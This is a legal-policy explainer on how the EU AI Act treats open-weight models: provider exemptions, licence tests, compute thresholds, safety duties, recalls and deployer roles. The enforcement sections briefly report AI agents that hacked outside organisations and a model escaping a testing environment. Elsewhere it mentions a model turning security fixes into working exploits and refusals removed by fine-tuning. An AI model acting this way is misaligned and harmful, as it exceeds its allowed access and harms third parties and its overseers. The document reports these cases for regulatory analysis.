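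Article 53(1) sets out the duties for every general-purpose model, unless an exemption applies. The official text in the European Commission's *Article 53* requires a provider to write technical documentation on how it trained and tested the model and what the tests found. The provider must keep this documentation up to date and give it to national authorities or the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body for models, on request.

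The provider must also prepare information for firms that want to build the model into their own systems. It must explain the model's capabilities and limitations well enough for those firms to comply with the Act, though the provider can protect its trade secrets.

The copyright duty comes from an older EU law, which lets people copy works for computer analysis if they have lawful access to them and the owner has not opted out. A newspaper might opt out with a machine-readable notice on its website. A model provider needs a policy for finding and respecting such notices.

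Finally, the provider must publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the content it used for training. This is the only one of the four duties that produces a public document. According to the law firm Paul Weiss, the Commission issued a template for the summary on 24 July 2025.

### What open-source developers can skip

Article 53(2) exempts open-source models from both documentation duties. Article 54 requires providers based outside the EU to appoint a representative inside it, but Article 54(6) exempts those who publish open-source models. They must still have a copyright policy, publish a summary of their training data, and cooperate with the authorities.

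The Commission gives two reasons for the exemption: open models help research and economic growth, and a developer that publishes the weights, the architecture and instructions for use has already made the model fairly transparent. But such a release needn't reveal whether the developer respected copyright or what it trained the model on, which developers of open models usually leave out. They must therefore still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

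The transparency argument is only partly convincing. Anyone can test a published model, but the weights don't show which tests the developer ran or what it found. Officials can still request information from an exempt developer, though the developer may not have the documents ready.

| Duty | Closed model without systemic risk | Open-source model without systemic risk | Any model with systemic risk |
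|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for authorities | Yes | No | Yes |
| Information for firms building on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Copyright policy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Public summary of training data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| EU representative, if based elsewhere | Yes | No | Yes |
| Risk assessment, incident reports and security | No | No | Yes |

### Which licences count as open source

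A model with published weights qualifies for the exemption only if its licence lets anyone obtain, use, modify and redistribute it. For example, the Commission says a licence fails if it allows only research or non-commercial use, forbids redistribution, requires a separate commercial licence for particular uses, or requires extra permission once a product has more than a certain number of users.

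Meta's licence for Llama 3.1 has a term of that last kind for companies with more than 700 million monthly users. Few companies are that large, but under the guidelines the term disqualifies the licence for everybody. Meta would therefore have to provide the full documentation even for the 70-billion-parameter version. Inkling 2 Mini's Apache licence has no such term and should qualify.

This test is stricter than the American definition of "published", which depended on whether people could freely pass the file on. A licence that let anyone copy a model but prohibited commercial use would probably have taken the weights outside US export control, but it would fail the European test.

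Developers may still ask for credit, or require people to share modified versions on the same terms. The Commission also accepts narrow bans on uses that would pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights. But another paragraph of its guidelines allows no limits on use except those about credit and sharing terms. A ban on designing weapons is probably acceptable, but a long list of forbidden uses might not be.

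The developer also can't charge for access, directly or indirectly. This rules out charging businesses while giving academics free access, offering the model only on the developer's own website with paid advertisements, and requiring users' personal data for anything beyond the model's security. The developer can still sell optional support and premium versions, provided that the free model remains fully usable without them.

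### The thresholds of 10^23 and 10^25 operations

The Act defines a general-purpose model by its ability to do many different tasks competently. That is hard to measure, so the Commission uses an indicator. It regards a model as general-purpose if training took more than 10^23 operations and the model can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. Developers use roughly this much computation to train a model with a billion parameters on a large amount of data, about 17 trillion tokens by the formula from the first section.

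The indicator can be wrong in both directions. A model that can only transcribe speech isn't general-purpose, even if its developer used 10^24 operations to train it. An unusually versatile model might be general-purpose even if its training compute is below the threshold.

The higher figure, 10^25, is in the Act itself. Under Article 51, a model has systemic risk if its capabilities "match or exceed" those of the most advanced models, and the Act presumes this for models trained with more than 10^25 operations. The Commission can also designate a model trained with less compute as having systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

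Inkling 2 Mini has 26 billion parameters. If it uses all of them for each token, its training would have passed 10^23 operations after 640 billion tokens, but would have reached 10^25 only after 64 trillion. It is almost certainly a general-purpose model and probably not one with systemic risk. Kimi K3, which uses 104 billion parameters per token, would reach 10^25 operations after about 16 trillion tokens, roughly as many as Meta used to train Llama 3.1 405B. Moonshot has probably trained it on at least that many.

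Training compute is as rough a guide to a model's capability under the Act as under the Diffusion Rule. DeepSeek-V3, one of the best open models of its time, reached only a third of the Act's threshold. Distillation is another way to get a capable model with little compute. A developer that trains a small model on a larger model's private output must count the operations used to generate that output, including discarded output, but not those used to train the larger model. The Diffusion Rule counted both in some cases.

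A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of training reaching 10^25 operations or of learning that it will. Because companies allocate their computers before a large training run, the notice may be due before training ends.

The provider can argue that its model isn't among the most advanced, but it bears the burden of proof. The Commission will consider benchmark scores and how far the compute exceeds the threshold. It won't accept safeguards as an argument, since in its view a model with safeguards still poses risks that someone has to manage. The systemic-risk duties continue to apply while the Commission decides.

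A developer whose open model trails the best closed ones by several months might try this route. The Commission expects the level that counts as "most advanced" to rise over time, but it hasn't specified how far behind a model must be. The threshold could also change. In 2026 a page on the Commission's website described it as "currently under review".

### Why the exemption ends at systemic risk

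Openness gives other firms information they can use to build on a model. It doesn't prevent someone from using the model to attack a power grid, so the argument for waiving the documentation duties doesn't extend to the safety duties. If anything, publication makes the risks harder to manage, because the developer loses control of the copies. In recital 112 of the Act, legislators called early notice especially important for models that developers plan to release openly, because compliance may be more difficult after release.

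One counterargument is that outside researchers can examine open weights and develop defences, whether the model is weak or very powerful. BIS chose not to restrict open weights partly for this reason. The EU's position is compatible with this argument, because a developer may draw on outside research when it assesses a model but remains responsible for the assessment.

The documentation duties also apply again at this level. The licence of a model like Kimi K3 therefore doesn't exempt its developer from any of the duties in the table, while the developer of a laptop model has only two of them.

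### Safety duties for a model that anyone can copy

Article 55 requires the provider of a systemic-risk model to evaluate it, including through adversarial testing, and to assess and reduce EU-level risks (text reproduced in RGPD's *Article 55*). The provider must also report serious incidents and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack.

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) turns these duties into ten commitments. Signing the Code is voluntary but is the simplest way to demonstrate compliance. Several of its measures mean something quite different for an open model.

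Before release, a signatory must examine the risks of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks, large-scale cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and people losing control of the model. It may proceed only if it judges the risks acceptable, with a safety margin in case someone disables the safeguards. The assessment must also cover versions of the model with few or no safeguards. Since users can fine-tune an open model into such a version, its developer can't rely much on training it to refuse harmful requests.

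Samwald and colleagues ask for safeguards that can withstand fine-tuning attacks and that suit how the developer releases the model. Some of their examples, such as filtering what users type, work only on a hosted service. Others could still help after publication. A developer can filter its training data, or give access to vetted users first and hold back the weights until it has seen how they use the model.

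Under the Code, the developer must give the AI Office a report, normally by the day of release, explaining why it considers the risks acceptable. A company that judges the risks of an open release acceptable can publish the model without waiting for the office to agree.

After release, the developer must keep looking for signs that its judgement was wrong. It can't read the conversations of someone running the model at home, but Samwald and colleagues list other monitoring methods, such as searching public forums, software repositories and known malware, collecting reports from users, or paying people who find faults. The developer must also give independent evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards. Publishing the weights can satisfy part of this requirement.

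Incident reports have short deadlines. If criminals use a downloaded model to cause a serious and irreversible disruption to the systems of a hospital that counts as critical infrastructure, the developer must report the incident within two days of learning that its model was involved. A developer that hosts its model might find the attack in its own logs, but with a downloaded model it would probably have to learn of the attack from the police, the press or the victim, and it might never find out.

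The security commitment ends when the developer publishes the weights, since they are no longer secret. It also exempts a closed model that is less capable than at least one model whose weights anyone can download. This resembles the Diffusion Rule's floor for closed models, but it compares capabilities instead of training compute. A closed model that was trained with little compute but is more capable than any downloadable model would therefore still be covered, whereas the American rule could have exempted it.

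Signatories to the Code promise to restrict, withdraw or recall the model "as necessary" if the risks become unacceptable after release. The Code includes no method for recalling copies that people have already downloaded.

### Enforcement so far

The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission couldn't enforce them for the first year. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information, evaluate models, request changes and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The EU has postponed some of the Act's rules on high-risk systems until at least December 2027, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026), but enforcement against model providers began on schedule.

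Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025, including Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek-V3, have until 2 August 2027 to comply. They don't have to retrain these models, and if information about the training data is no longer available, they can explain that in the copyright policy and the public summary.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of systemic-risk models received additional questions about Article 55. The recipients' names aren't public, and some may be open-weight developers.

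The best-known case concerns closed models. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers dispute whether the Act applies, including whether it covers a model that escapes from a testing environment.

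No action against an open-weight provider appears to have become public by early December 2026. That is weak evidence of how the Commission will treat such providers, because its powers are only four months old and its resources are limited. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). By October the Commission faced criticism over the pace of enforcement and the resources behind it (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*).

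### What a recall could do about downloaded copies

The European Commission's strongest power over a model is in *Article 93*, under which it can request that a provider restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. The Commission can fine a provider that doesn't comply. In September 2026, after incidents involving OpenAI's agents, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that in extreme cases "we can also restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

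The Act defines withdrawal and recall only for AI systems. Withdrawing a system means preventing its further supply, and recalling it means getting it back from users, taking it out of service or disabling it. The provider of a hosted model can do both by switching off access, as Anthropic did with Fable 5.

If the Commission requested a recall of Inkling 2 Mini, Thinking Machines Lab could delete the files from its Hugging Face page, shut down any service of its own that runs the model, and ask users to stop using it. It couldn't delete a copy on someone's laptop in Lyon. Nor could it cancel that person's permission to use the model, because the Apache licence is irrevocable. The laptop's owner would have no duty under Article 93, which applies only to providers.

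Other people could also upload the file again. Hugging Face might remove those copies voluntarily, but the Commission couldn't use Article 93 to force it to, because a host isn't the model's provider. A recall would still slow the model's spread and stop the developer from promoting it, and cautious businesses might stop using it. A recall, like a takedown request, would probably work better against a model the size of Kimi K3.

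The Commission can do far more before publication, while the developer has the only copies. It should already know about a systemic-risk model from the compulsory notice, and *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can evaluate models before release. If it found a serious danger then, a request to restrict release could keep the weights off the internet. The legal dispute over OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents is therefore relevant to open models too. If the Act does not cover models still in testing, the Commission might have no firm power over an open model until people have begun to download it.

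### Providers outside the EU

The Act applies to anyone who places a model on the EU market, wherever they are. A Chinese developer that uploads weights for Europeans to download has the same duties as a French one. A developer outside the EU must also appoint a representative in the EU before release if its model has systemic risk or its licence doesn't qualify as open source. The Commission can contact the representative, but the representative can't recall weights that people have already downloaded.

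The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists the French open-weight developer Mistral AI, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic among its signatories. xAI has signed only the safety chapter. As of September 2026, the list included neither Meta nor any of the main Chinese open-weight developers, such as DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai. Companies that don't sign aren't breaking the law, but they have to show in some other way that they comply with the AI Act, and the Commission warns that they may receive more requests for information and access.

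The Commission can put more pressure on developers that have more to lose in Europe. Alibaba has a good deal to lose, because the German engineering company Siemens is building its Qwen models into industrial software, according to Huxiu's *欧盟的“有条件需要* (2026), and a fine or a restriction could threaten such business. A Chinese laboratory with no European office or customers could ignore a fine more easily, and the Commission would have trouble collecting it. The laboratory's weights would remain available from any host willing to carry them.

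A developer can also try to avoid the Act by clearly excluding the EU from the places where people may distribute or use its model. If a European firm then builds the model into a product and sells it in the EU, the Commission treats that firm as the model's provider, so the firm would have to publish a summary of the training data even though it had never seen that data.

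## What the EU AI Act requires of those who run a downloaded model

The EU AI Act does not require anyone to get permission to run a downloaded model. People who run one for private purposes have none of the duties that the Act places on users, whom it calls deployers. A business that runs the same model has a few light duties, and many more if it uses the model for a purpose that the Act treats as high-risk, such as choosing whom to hire. The Act also bans some uses.

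Suppose five people or companies in the EU download the same model. It has 70 billion parameters, its developer trained it on 15 trillion tokens, and its Apache licence lets anyone use and share it. It is a general-purpose model but falls below the Act's threshold for systemic risk.

| Who runs the model | Role under the Act | What they must do |
|---|---|---|
| A hobbyist at home | Neither provider nor deployer | Nothing, though some bans can apply |
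| A company that drafts internal documents | Deployer, and possibly provider of its own chat tool | Support staff training in AI; label certain published content |
| A company that ranks job applicants | Deployer, and usually provider of the ranking system | The same for now, plus the high-risk duties from 2 December 2027 |
| Someone who fine-tunes the model and republishes it | Usually neither; a model provider only after a huge amount of further training | Usually nothing |
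| A firm that sells a product built on the model | Provider of the product | Tell people they are dealing with AI and mark generated content; for some products, high-risk duties from December 2027 or August 2028 |

The dates come from *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, which amended the Act in July 2026. It postponed the high-risk duties by 16 months for sensitive uses such as recruitment, and by a year for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Legislators said the technical standards and the national authorities weren't ready. The regulation also relaxed a rule on training staff and banned making sexual images of people without their consent.

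### How a user can also become a provider

Unlike the duties in the previous section, which apply to models, most of the rules for users apply to AI systems. Downloaded weights become part of a system when someone adds software, even a free chat program on a laptop, that passes questions to the model and returns its answers.

Article 3(4), as quoted in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 2*, defines a deployer as a person or organisation "using an AI system under its authority", except in a personal, non-professional activity. According to the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), authority means responsibility for the decision to use the system and for how it is used. When employees follow their company's procedures, the company is the deployer.

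The definition of a provider is broader for systems than for models, because it also covers whoever develops a system and puts it into service under their own name, even if only for their own use. The Commission gives the example of a public authority that is both provider and deployer because it builds and uses its own scoring system to predict benefit fraud.

Running a downloaded model can be more burdensome for a business than using a hosted service. A company that downloads weights often assembles the system itself, so it can take on duties that would fall to the chatbot's operator if it used an online chatbot instead.

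Article 2(12) exempts AI systems released under free and open-source licences, but the exemption has little effect. It doesn't cover systems that are high-risk or that fall under the bans in Article 5 or the transparency rules in Article 50. The transparency rules cover systems that talk to people or generate text, images, audio or video, which includes practically every program built on a language model. Osborne (2025), in *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act*, points out that the remaining systems, such as spam filters, have no obligations under the Act anyway.

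### Why the hobbyist has no deployer duties

Two provisions exempt hobbyists. The definition of a deployer excludes personal, non-professional activity, and Article 2(10) separately exempts individuals engaged in a "purely personal non-professional activity" from deployers' obligations.

The exemption fits the Act's design. The Act resembles EU product safety law, which mainly controls what companies may sell and largely leaves private use alone. Many of the duties would also make little sense at home, since they involve training staff, assigning supervisors and informing workers.

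The exemption applies even to sensitive systems. In the Commission's examples, a homeowner can use facial recognition to watch the front door, and an autistic person can use a program that recognises other people's emotions, without taking on a deployer's duties. The company that sells the emotion recognition program must still meet all the requirements for a high-risk system.

The Commission considers an activity professional if a person regularly earns money from it or does it as part of a business, trade, occupation or freelance job. Someone who uses the model to write stories for their grandchildren is exempt, but would become a deployer if they sold the stories every month. This would change little, because an author with no staff has nobody to train, and Article 50 requires disclosure only for certain published content.

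Unpaid publishing is harder to classify. Suppose the hobbyist runs a free blog on local elections and posts the model's articles without checking them. A business doing this would have to disclose that a machine wrote them. The Commission's test is mostly about money and work, which suggests that the blogger is exempt. But the EU's Court of Justice held in *Lindqvist* (2003) that publishing other people's data on a public website isn't a purely personal activity under data protection law. If the court read the AI Act the same way, the blogger would be a deployer.

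The wording has another gap, because Article 2(10) exempts people only from deployers' obligations, not from providers'. A hobbyist who connects the weights to a homemade chat program has arguably developed a system and put it into service for their own use. Read literally, the Act might then require the hobbyist to mark the program's output as machine-generated. This reading is weak because a provider must act under its own name or trademark, and someone running an unnamed program on a laptop hardly does that. It would also be odd to exempt people from deployers' duties while holding them to providers' duties.

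### Whether the Article 5 bans bind the hobbyist

Article 5 bans the supply and use of AI for certain purposes. Most of these bans are unlikely to affect someone at home. They cover practices such as inferring employees' emotions at work or predicting from someone's personality alone that they will commit a crime. But Article 5 also covers things a hobbyist could do with a model that can analyse photographs, such as building a facial recognition database by collecting strangers' pictures indiscriminately from the internet, or sorting people by their supposed religion or sexual orientation.

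The text leaves unclear whether the bans apply to private individuals. Evans and Nance, in *Prohibited practices under the AI Act*, observe that Article 5 refers to "the use" of a system without mentioning deployers. They argue that anyone who supplies a banned system is covered, even if they don't meet the definition of a provider. By the same reasoning, the ban on use could bind people who aren't deployers.

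The opposing argument is that a ban on using a system is an obligation on its user, and that Article 2(10) removes a user's obligations when the use is personal. This seems the more natural reading, because it would be strange for legislators to exempt private use in general but still subject the people they exempt to the highest fines in the Act, up to €35 million.

The European Commission accepts the exemption for purely personal activity but doesn't regard criminal activity as purely personal, even if the person gains nothing from it. Other unlawful activity, such as a breach of data protection law, can still be purely personal. In that case the AI Act doesn't apply, but the law that was breached does.

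If the hobbyist has the model pose as a grandson in trouble and persuade an elderly neighbour to hand over their savings, the exemption doesn't apply, because fraud is a crime. The hobbyist could then breach the Act's bans on harmful manipulation as well as the criminal law. Someone who collects strangers' faces for a private database probably breaks data protection law, but under the Commission's approach the AI Act doesn't apply to them unless this is also a crime where they live.

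These guidelines aren't binding either, so a court could take a different view. They also tell deployers not to bypass a model's safeguards to do something Article 5 bans. But Article 5 doesn't ban merely running a model whose refusals someone has removed.

### The new ban on sexual images

A further ban took effect on 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). It covers AI that generates child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate or sexually explicit images, video or audio of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. It also covers AI that alters existing material to make it more revealing. Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026) reports fines of up to €35 million or, for a company, 7% of worldwide turnover if that is higher.

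The ban applies differently to suppliers and users. A company may not supply a system intended to make such material. It also may not supply a system that lacks reasonable safeguards and can foreseeably and repeatedly make such material without significant technical modification. A user breaks the ban only by using a system in order to make such material.

According to the law's preamble, a deployer breaks the ban by bypassing a lawful image generator's safeguards, or by using a generator that has none, to make the forbidden images. A deployer may still make lawful images with a generator that lacks the required safeguards, and accidentally producing a forbidden image does not break the ban.

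By the test in the first section, running the generator is unregulated, because the same person could lawfully use it to draw a mountain.

It is less clear whether the new ban applies to people at home. The condition on use refers to a "deployer", a word that legislators didn't use in the older bans, which makes it harder to argue that the ban also covers people who aren't deployers. If it covers only deployers, it applies to private users only when their activity isn't personal, for example because it is criminal.

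Making child sexual abuse material is generally a crime in EU countries, so under the Commission's approach the ban applies to someone who makes it at home. The law on images of adults is less uniform. A 2024 EU directive on violence against women requires countries to criminalise making fake sexual images of someone and then publishing them, if this is likely to cause serious harm. It doesn't require them to criminalise making such images and keeping them private. Someone who makes a fake nude of a colleague and never shows it to anyone might therefore break the AI Act in one EU country but not in another.

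The Commission may settle the point in its guidelines on the ban. It is consulting on a draft until 8 January 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026).

Early enforcement has concentrated on distribution. Benton (2026) reports in *The EU ban on sexualised AI deepfake apps takes effect* that, as the ban began, the Commission demanded information from Apple, Google and Meta about how they stop such apps from spreading on their platforms. Those demands do little about someone who runs an image generator at home. Officials would probably learn of them only if an image got out and the victim complained.

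### The company that drafts documents

According to the European Commission's *Scope and objectives*, people can use most AI systems without additional legal obligations. A company that uses the model to draft memos and contracts has almost no such obligations.

The company does have a duty under Article 4, on "AI literacy". Originally, it had to ensure, as far as it could, that its staff knew enough about AI. Since the Digital Omnibus, it only has to take measures to support their learning and doesn't have to guarantee that any employee reaches a particular level. For a drafting tool, a short course on checking the model's facts and protecting confidential information might be enough.

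Under Article 50, the company must also disclose the use of AI when it publishes a deepfake, or when it publishes AI-generated text to inform the public about a matter of public interest. The text rule doesn't cover internal memos, and it has an exception for text that a person has reviewed and for which someone takes editorial responsibility. A water company that automatically posted a contamination warning written by the model would have to disclose that AI wrote it. It wouldn't have to if an employee checked the warning first and the company took editorial responsibility for it.

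If the company built its own chat tool around the weights, it may also be the tool's provider. Article 50 requires providers to make sure people know they are dealing with a machine, unless that is obvious, and to mark generated content so that software can detect it. Providers whose systems were on the market before August 2026 had until 2 December to add the marking.

Legislators presumably had public chatbots and image generators in mind, not a program that twelve employees use to write memos. The marking duty doesn't apply to systems that only help with standard editing, which would cover a grammar checker but probably not a tool that writes whole drafts. If the company installs a finished program that another firm supplies under its own name, that firm is the provider and has the marking duty.

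### The company that ranks job applicants

Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses of AI, including filtering job applications and evaluating candidates. Some systems intended for these uses are not classed as high-risk because they do only a narrow task, such as sorting files into folders. But a system that profiles people is always high-risk, and ranking candidates by their experience and abilities is profiling.

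The company is a deployer, and it will usually be the ranking system's provider as well. If it wrote software that feeds CVs to the model and collects scores, it developed a high-risk system for its own use. If it adapted a general chat program, Article 25 applies: anyone who changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes over as its provider. It's less certain that a manager who once pastes three CVs into a chat window has changed the system's intended purpose. The Commission has published draft guidelines on which systems are high-risk, according to Paul Weiss' *Next stop on the Digital Omnibus*.

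From December 2027, Article 26 will require the company, as deployer, to:

- follow the system's instructions and monitor how it works
- give competent people the authority to oversee it
- use relevant input data, as far as it controls that data
- keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months
- tell applicants that it is using the system to help make decisions about them

Rejected applicants will also be able to ask for an explanation of the system's part in the decision. Article 27 requires some deployers, mainly public bodies, banks and insurers, to assess the effect on people's fundamental rights.

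The provider's duties are much heavier. The company will need a risk management system, technical documentation, tests of accuracy and security, and an entry in an EU database. It can assess its own compliance, because recruitment systems don't need an outside inspector.

Some of the Act's requirements for high-risk systems will be difficult to meet with a downloaded model. Article 10 sets quality standards for the data used to train a high-risk system, but developers of open-weight models seldom release their training data. Article 25(4) requires the maker of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with the supplier of any model inside it, covering the information and help the maker needs. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose model.

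Read literally, Article 25(4) requires an employer that downloads weights from Hugging Face to have a written agreement with a developer that is unaware of the employer. This is hard to reconcile with Article 53, which excuses the same developer from preparing information for firms that build on its model. The Digital Omnibus has made the conflict more serious by adding fines for breaches of Article 25(4).

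If the employer adapted someone else's chat program, the European Union's amendments also entitle it to documentation, a list of known limitations and technical access from the program's provider. But the provider doesn't have to supply any of these if it has clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. A sentence in the instructions would probably be enough, so cautious providers are likely to include one.

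The company may be able to avoid the high-risk duties for years if it puts its system into service before 2 December 2027, because the duties then apply only if the system's design changes significantly after that date. Running the model locally makes this exception easier to use, since the company can leave its own copy of the weights unchanged for as long as it likes. Switching to a newer model would probably count as a significant change, although the amendments don't specify this. Public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if the design stays the same.

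During that time, data protection and discrimination law still apply to the company's hiring, as do the Article 5 bans. For example, an employer may not use a model to infer its employees' emotions except for medical or safety reasons, even if the model's terms of use allow it. National authorities enforce these rules, and anyone who believes a company has broken them can complain.

### The person who fine-tunes and republishes the model

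The Act doesn't specify how much someone must change a model to become the provider of a new one. The European Commission's test is whether the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its practical indicator is whether the modification used more than a third as much compute as the original training.

Suppose someone fine-tunes the 70-billion-parameter model on 10 million tokens of legal text. By the formula in the first section:

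**fine-tuning: 6 × (7 × 10^10) × 10^7 ≈ 4.2 × 10^18 operations**

**one third of the original training: (6.3 × 10^24) ÷ 3 = 2.1 × 10^24 operations**

The threshold is 500,000 times what the fine-tuning used. Because the number of parameters is the same in both calculations, only the number of tokens differs, and the modifier would have to train on 5 trillion tokens to reach the threshold. By arithmetic alone, a server with eight H100s running at 40% of peak speed would finish the legal fine-tuning in about 22 minutes but take 21 years to reach the threshold.

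If a modifier can't find out or estimate the original training compute, the Commission instead uses a third of the Act's general thresholds, which is about 3.3 × 10^22 operations for an ordinary general-purpose model and 3.3 × 10^24 for one with systemic risk. For this model, the fallback would be only about a sixtieth of the normal threshold, but reaching the fallback would still require training on roughly 80 billion tokens.

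The Commission chose a proportion instead of a fixed number so that the rule would treat large and small models alike. It reasons that someone who has added this much training has probably used a lot of new data, and that the original developer couldn't have foreseen the resulting changes in risk. It acknowledges that few modifications reach the threshold today and describes the rule as mainly forward-looking.

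Compute is arguably a poor measure of how dangerous a modification is, because a user can remove a model's refusals with a tiny fraction of this amount. The Act partly addresses this for systemic-risk models, since the original developer should already have assessed what the model can do without its safeguards. But the model in this example is below that level, so nobody has to make such an assessment. A person who removes its refusals and uploads the result doesn't become a model provider under the one-third indicator, although the Commission could still argue that such a change is significant.

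A modifier who passes the threshold has a model provider's usual duties, but only for the modification and the data used in it. If the original model had systemic risk, the new one is presumed to have it too. The modifier must then notify the Commission and take on all the safety duties.

A company that keeps the modified model private may still count as its provider. The Commission treats a model as placed on the market if a company uses it internally for processes that are essential to serving customers or that affect people's rights. A bank that trained the model on another 5 trillion tokens and used it to assess loan applications could therefore become a model provider.

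The one-third rule doesn't protect someone who publishes a banned system. Suppose a person fine-tunes an image generator to undress people in photographs and offers it as a finished app. The new Article 5 ban would apply because of the app's purpose, even if the fine-tuning took ten minutes and the licence was open. If they uploaded the weights instead of an app, they might argue that weights aren't a system, and the outcome could depend on whether they also supplied software to run them.

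### The firm that sells a product

A firm that builds the model into a product and sells it under its own name is the provider of the resulting AI system, and its business customers are the deployers. The model's developer normally remains the provider of the model. The Act covers products sold as downloads or physical copies as well as online services, so the firm still has its duties when customers run everything on their own computers.

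The firm's duties depend on the product. If it sells a customer-service chatbot, it must design the chatbot so that people know they are talking to a machine, and mark the generated text as AI-generated. If it sells software for ranking job applicants, it will have a high-risk provider's duties from December 2027. For AI that performs a safety function in a regulated product such as a lift, those duties begin in August 2028. The Digital Omnibus narrowed this second group by excluding features that only add convenience or efficiency.

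An employer that buys finished recruitment software is usually only a deployer, so it avoids the documentation and testing it would need for its own system. A small company might therefore prefer to buy such software, even if it could run the same open model for free.

The Act can also apply to businesses outside the EU. If a recruitment agency in Boston runs the model on its own server and sends the rankings to a client in Munich, the Act covers the agency because the client uses the output in the EU.

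### A model whose maker excludes the EU

Some developers don't license their models for use in the EU. Meta's terms for Llama 4 and the multimodal Llama 3.2 models, which can process images as well as text, grant no rights to people who live in the EU or companies with their main place of business there. The terms make an exception for end users of products that contain the models.

As the previous section explained, a firm that sells a product built on an excluded model can become the model's provider. The European Commission also applies this rule to any firm that builds such a model into a system and puts the system into service in the EU, even if only for internal use. The company that drafts documents might therefore take on a model provider's duties if it chose an excluded model.

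This happens only if the developer has clearly and unequivocally excluded the EU, including for systems that other firms intend to sell there. Meta's terms may not go that far. They allow end users in the EU to use products that include Llama 4, so an American firm can apparently build such a product and sell it to Europeans. In that case, Meta arguably remains the provider of the model.

A hobbyist in Lyon who downloads Llama 4 for private use has no deployer duties under the AI Act, but Meta could object because the hobbyist has no licence from it.

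## Whether the law should reach further, and proposals that would

Neither the United States nor the European Union requires permission to run a published model on an ordinary computer. Supporters argue that harmful acts are already crimes and that nobody could police private use. Critics argue that this leaves a gap in the law, which becomes more dangerous as stronger models are released. Many people who want new laws would impose no new duties on users, but would impose them on the companies that publish the weights, host them or supply the computing power.

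### The case for leaving private use alone

The criminal law already covers harmful acts, so on this view requiring a licence to run a model would burden millions of harmless users and add little. The argument works well for fraud or harassment, where a victim can complain and a court can order compensation. It works less well for an attack that kills many people, because punishment comes too late, or for hackers in a country that won't extradite them.

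Open models also help defenders. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) urges policymakers to preserve a mix of open and proprietary models so that defensive tools can spread widely. A small software firm, for instance, can search its code for flaws without sending it to another company. It's uncertain whether defenders gain more than attackers. When GLM-5.3 turned published Firefox fixes into working attacks, the users in danger were those who hadn't yet received the update, and a defender with the same model couldn't have gotten it to them any faster.

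In August 2025 Michael Kratsios, the Trump White House's science and technology director, suggested that the United States opposed export controls on open-weight models, according to Export Compliance Daily's *White House Official* (2025). A year later the administration was considering restrictions on Chinese open-weight models. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations responded with a letter warning against broad limits on open models, according to an article in Lawfare.

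The argument that nobody could enforce a rule on private use is stronger for small models than for large ones. Police can't find a 20-gigabyte file on a memory stick without searching its owner. But Webster (2026) points out in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that the most capable open models can need millions of dollars' worth of hardware to run at full capacity. Few people own that much equipment, and officials could identify many of them through chip sales and data-centre contracts. Large models may be easier to police only for a while, given Epoch AI's finding that models that run on consumer graphics cards caught up with the frontier within a year.

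Lawmakers have restricted other things that are hard to detect in a private home. A 2019 EU regulation forbids members of the public to possess certain chemicals used in home-made explosives, such as strong hydrogen peroxide, without a licence from their country, and requires sellers to report suspicious purchases. Police rarely search homes for these chemicals, but the regulation gives shops a reason to refuse a sale and lets prosecutors charge someone who has the chemicals but hasn't yet built a bomb. The comparison with AI models is imperfect, because someone who uses up a chemical has to buy more, whereas a model file lasts indefinitely and costs almost nothing to copy.

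### Whether the gap is becoming more dangerous

Critics can point to the June 2026 order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5. If hacking ability justified cutting off a model whose operator could monitor and refuse requests, the same ability is at least as worrying in a model with no operator. If open models stayed four to seven months behind, as AISI estimated, one would match what the two Anthropic models could do in June between October 2026 and January 2027.

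That date is uncertain. Webster cites a joint American and British assessment that rated recent Chinese models as significantly behind in offensive cyber capabilities. And Anthropic disputed the danger that led to the order, so the order may be a poor guide to which abilities are too dangerous to publish.

In *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models*, MacCarthy (2026) calls for mandatory safety testing of every model, wherever it was made. In a later article for Tech Policy Press, MacCarthy calls a ban on open models a terrible idea, but argues that their ordinary use, like that of closed models, poses significant and foreseeable risks. MacCarthy would therefore require developers to reduce those risks to an acceptable level and would bar them from publishing a model that fails its tests.

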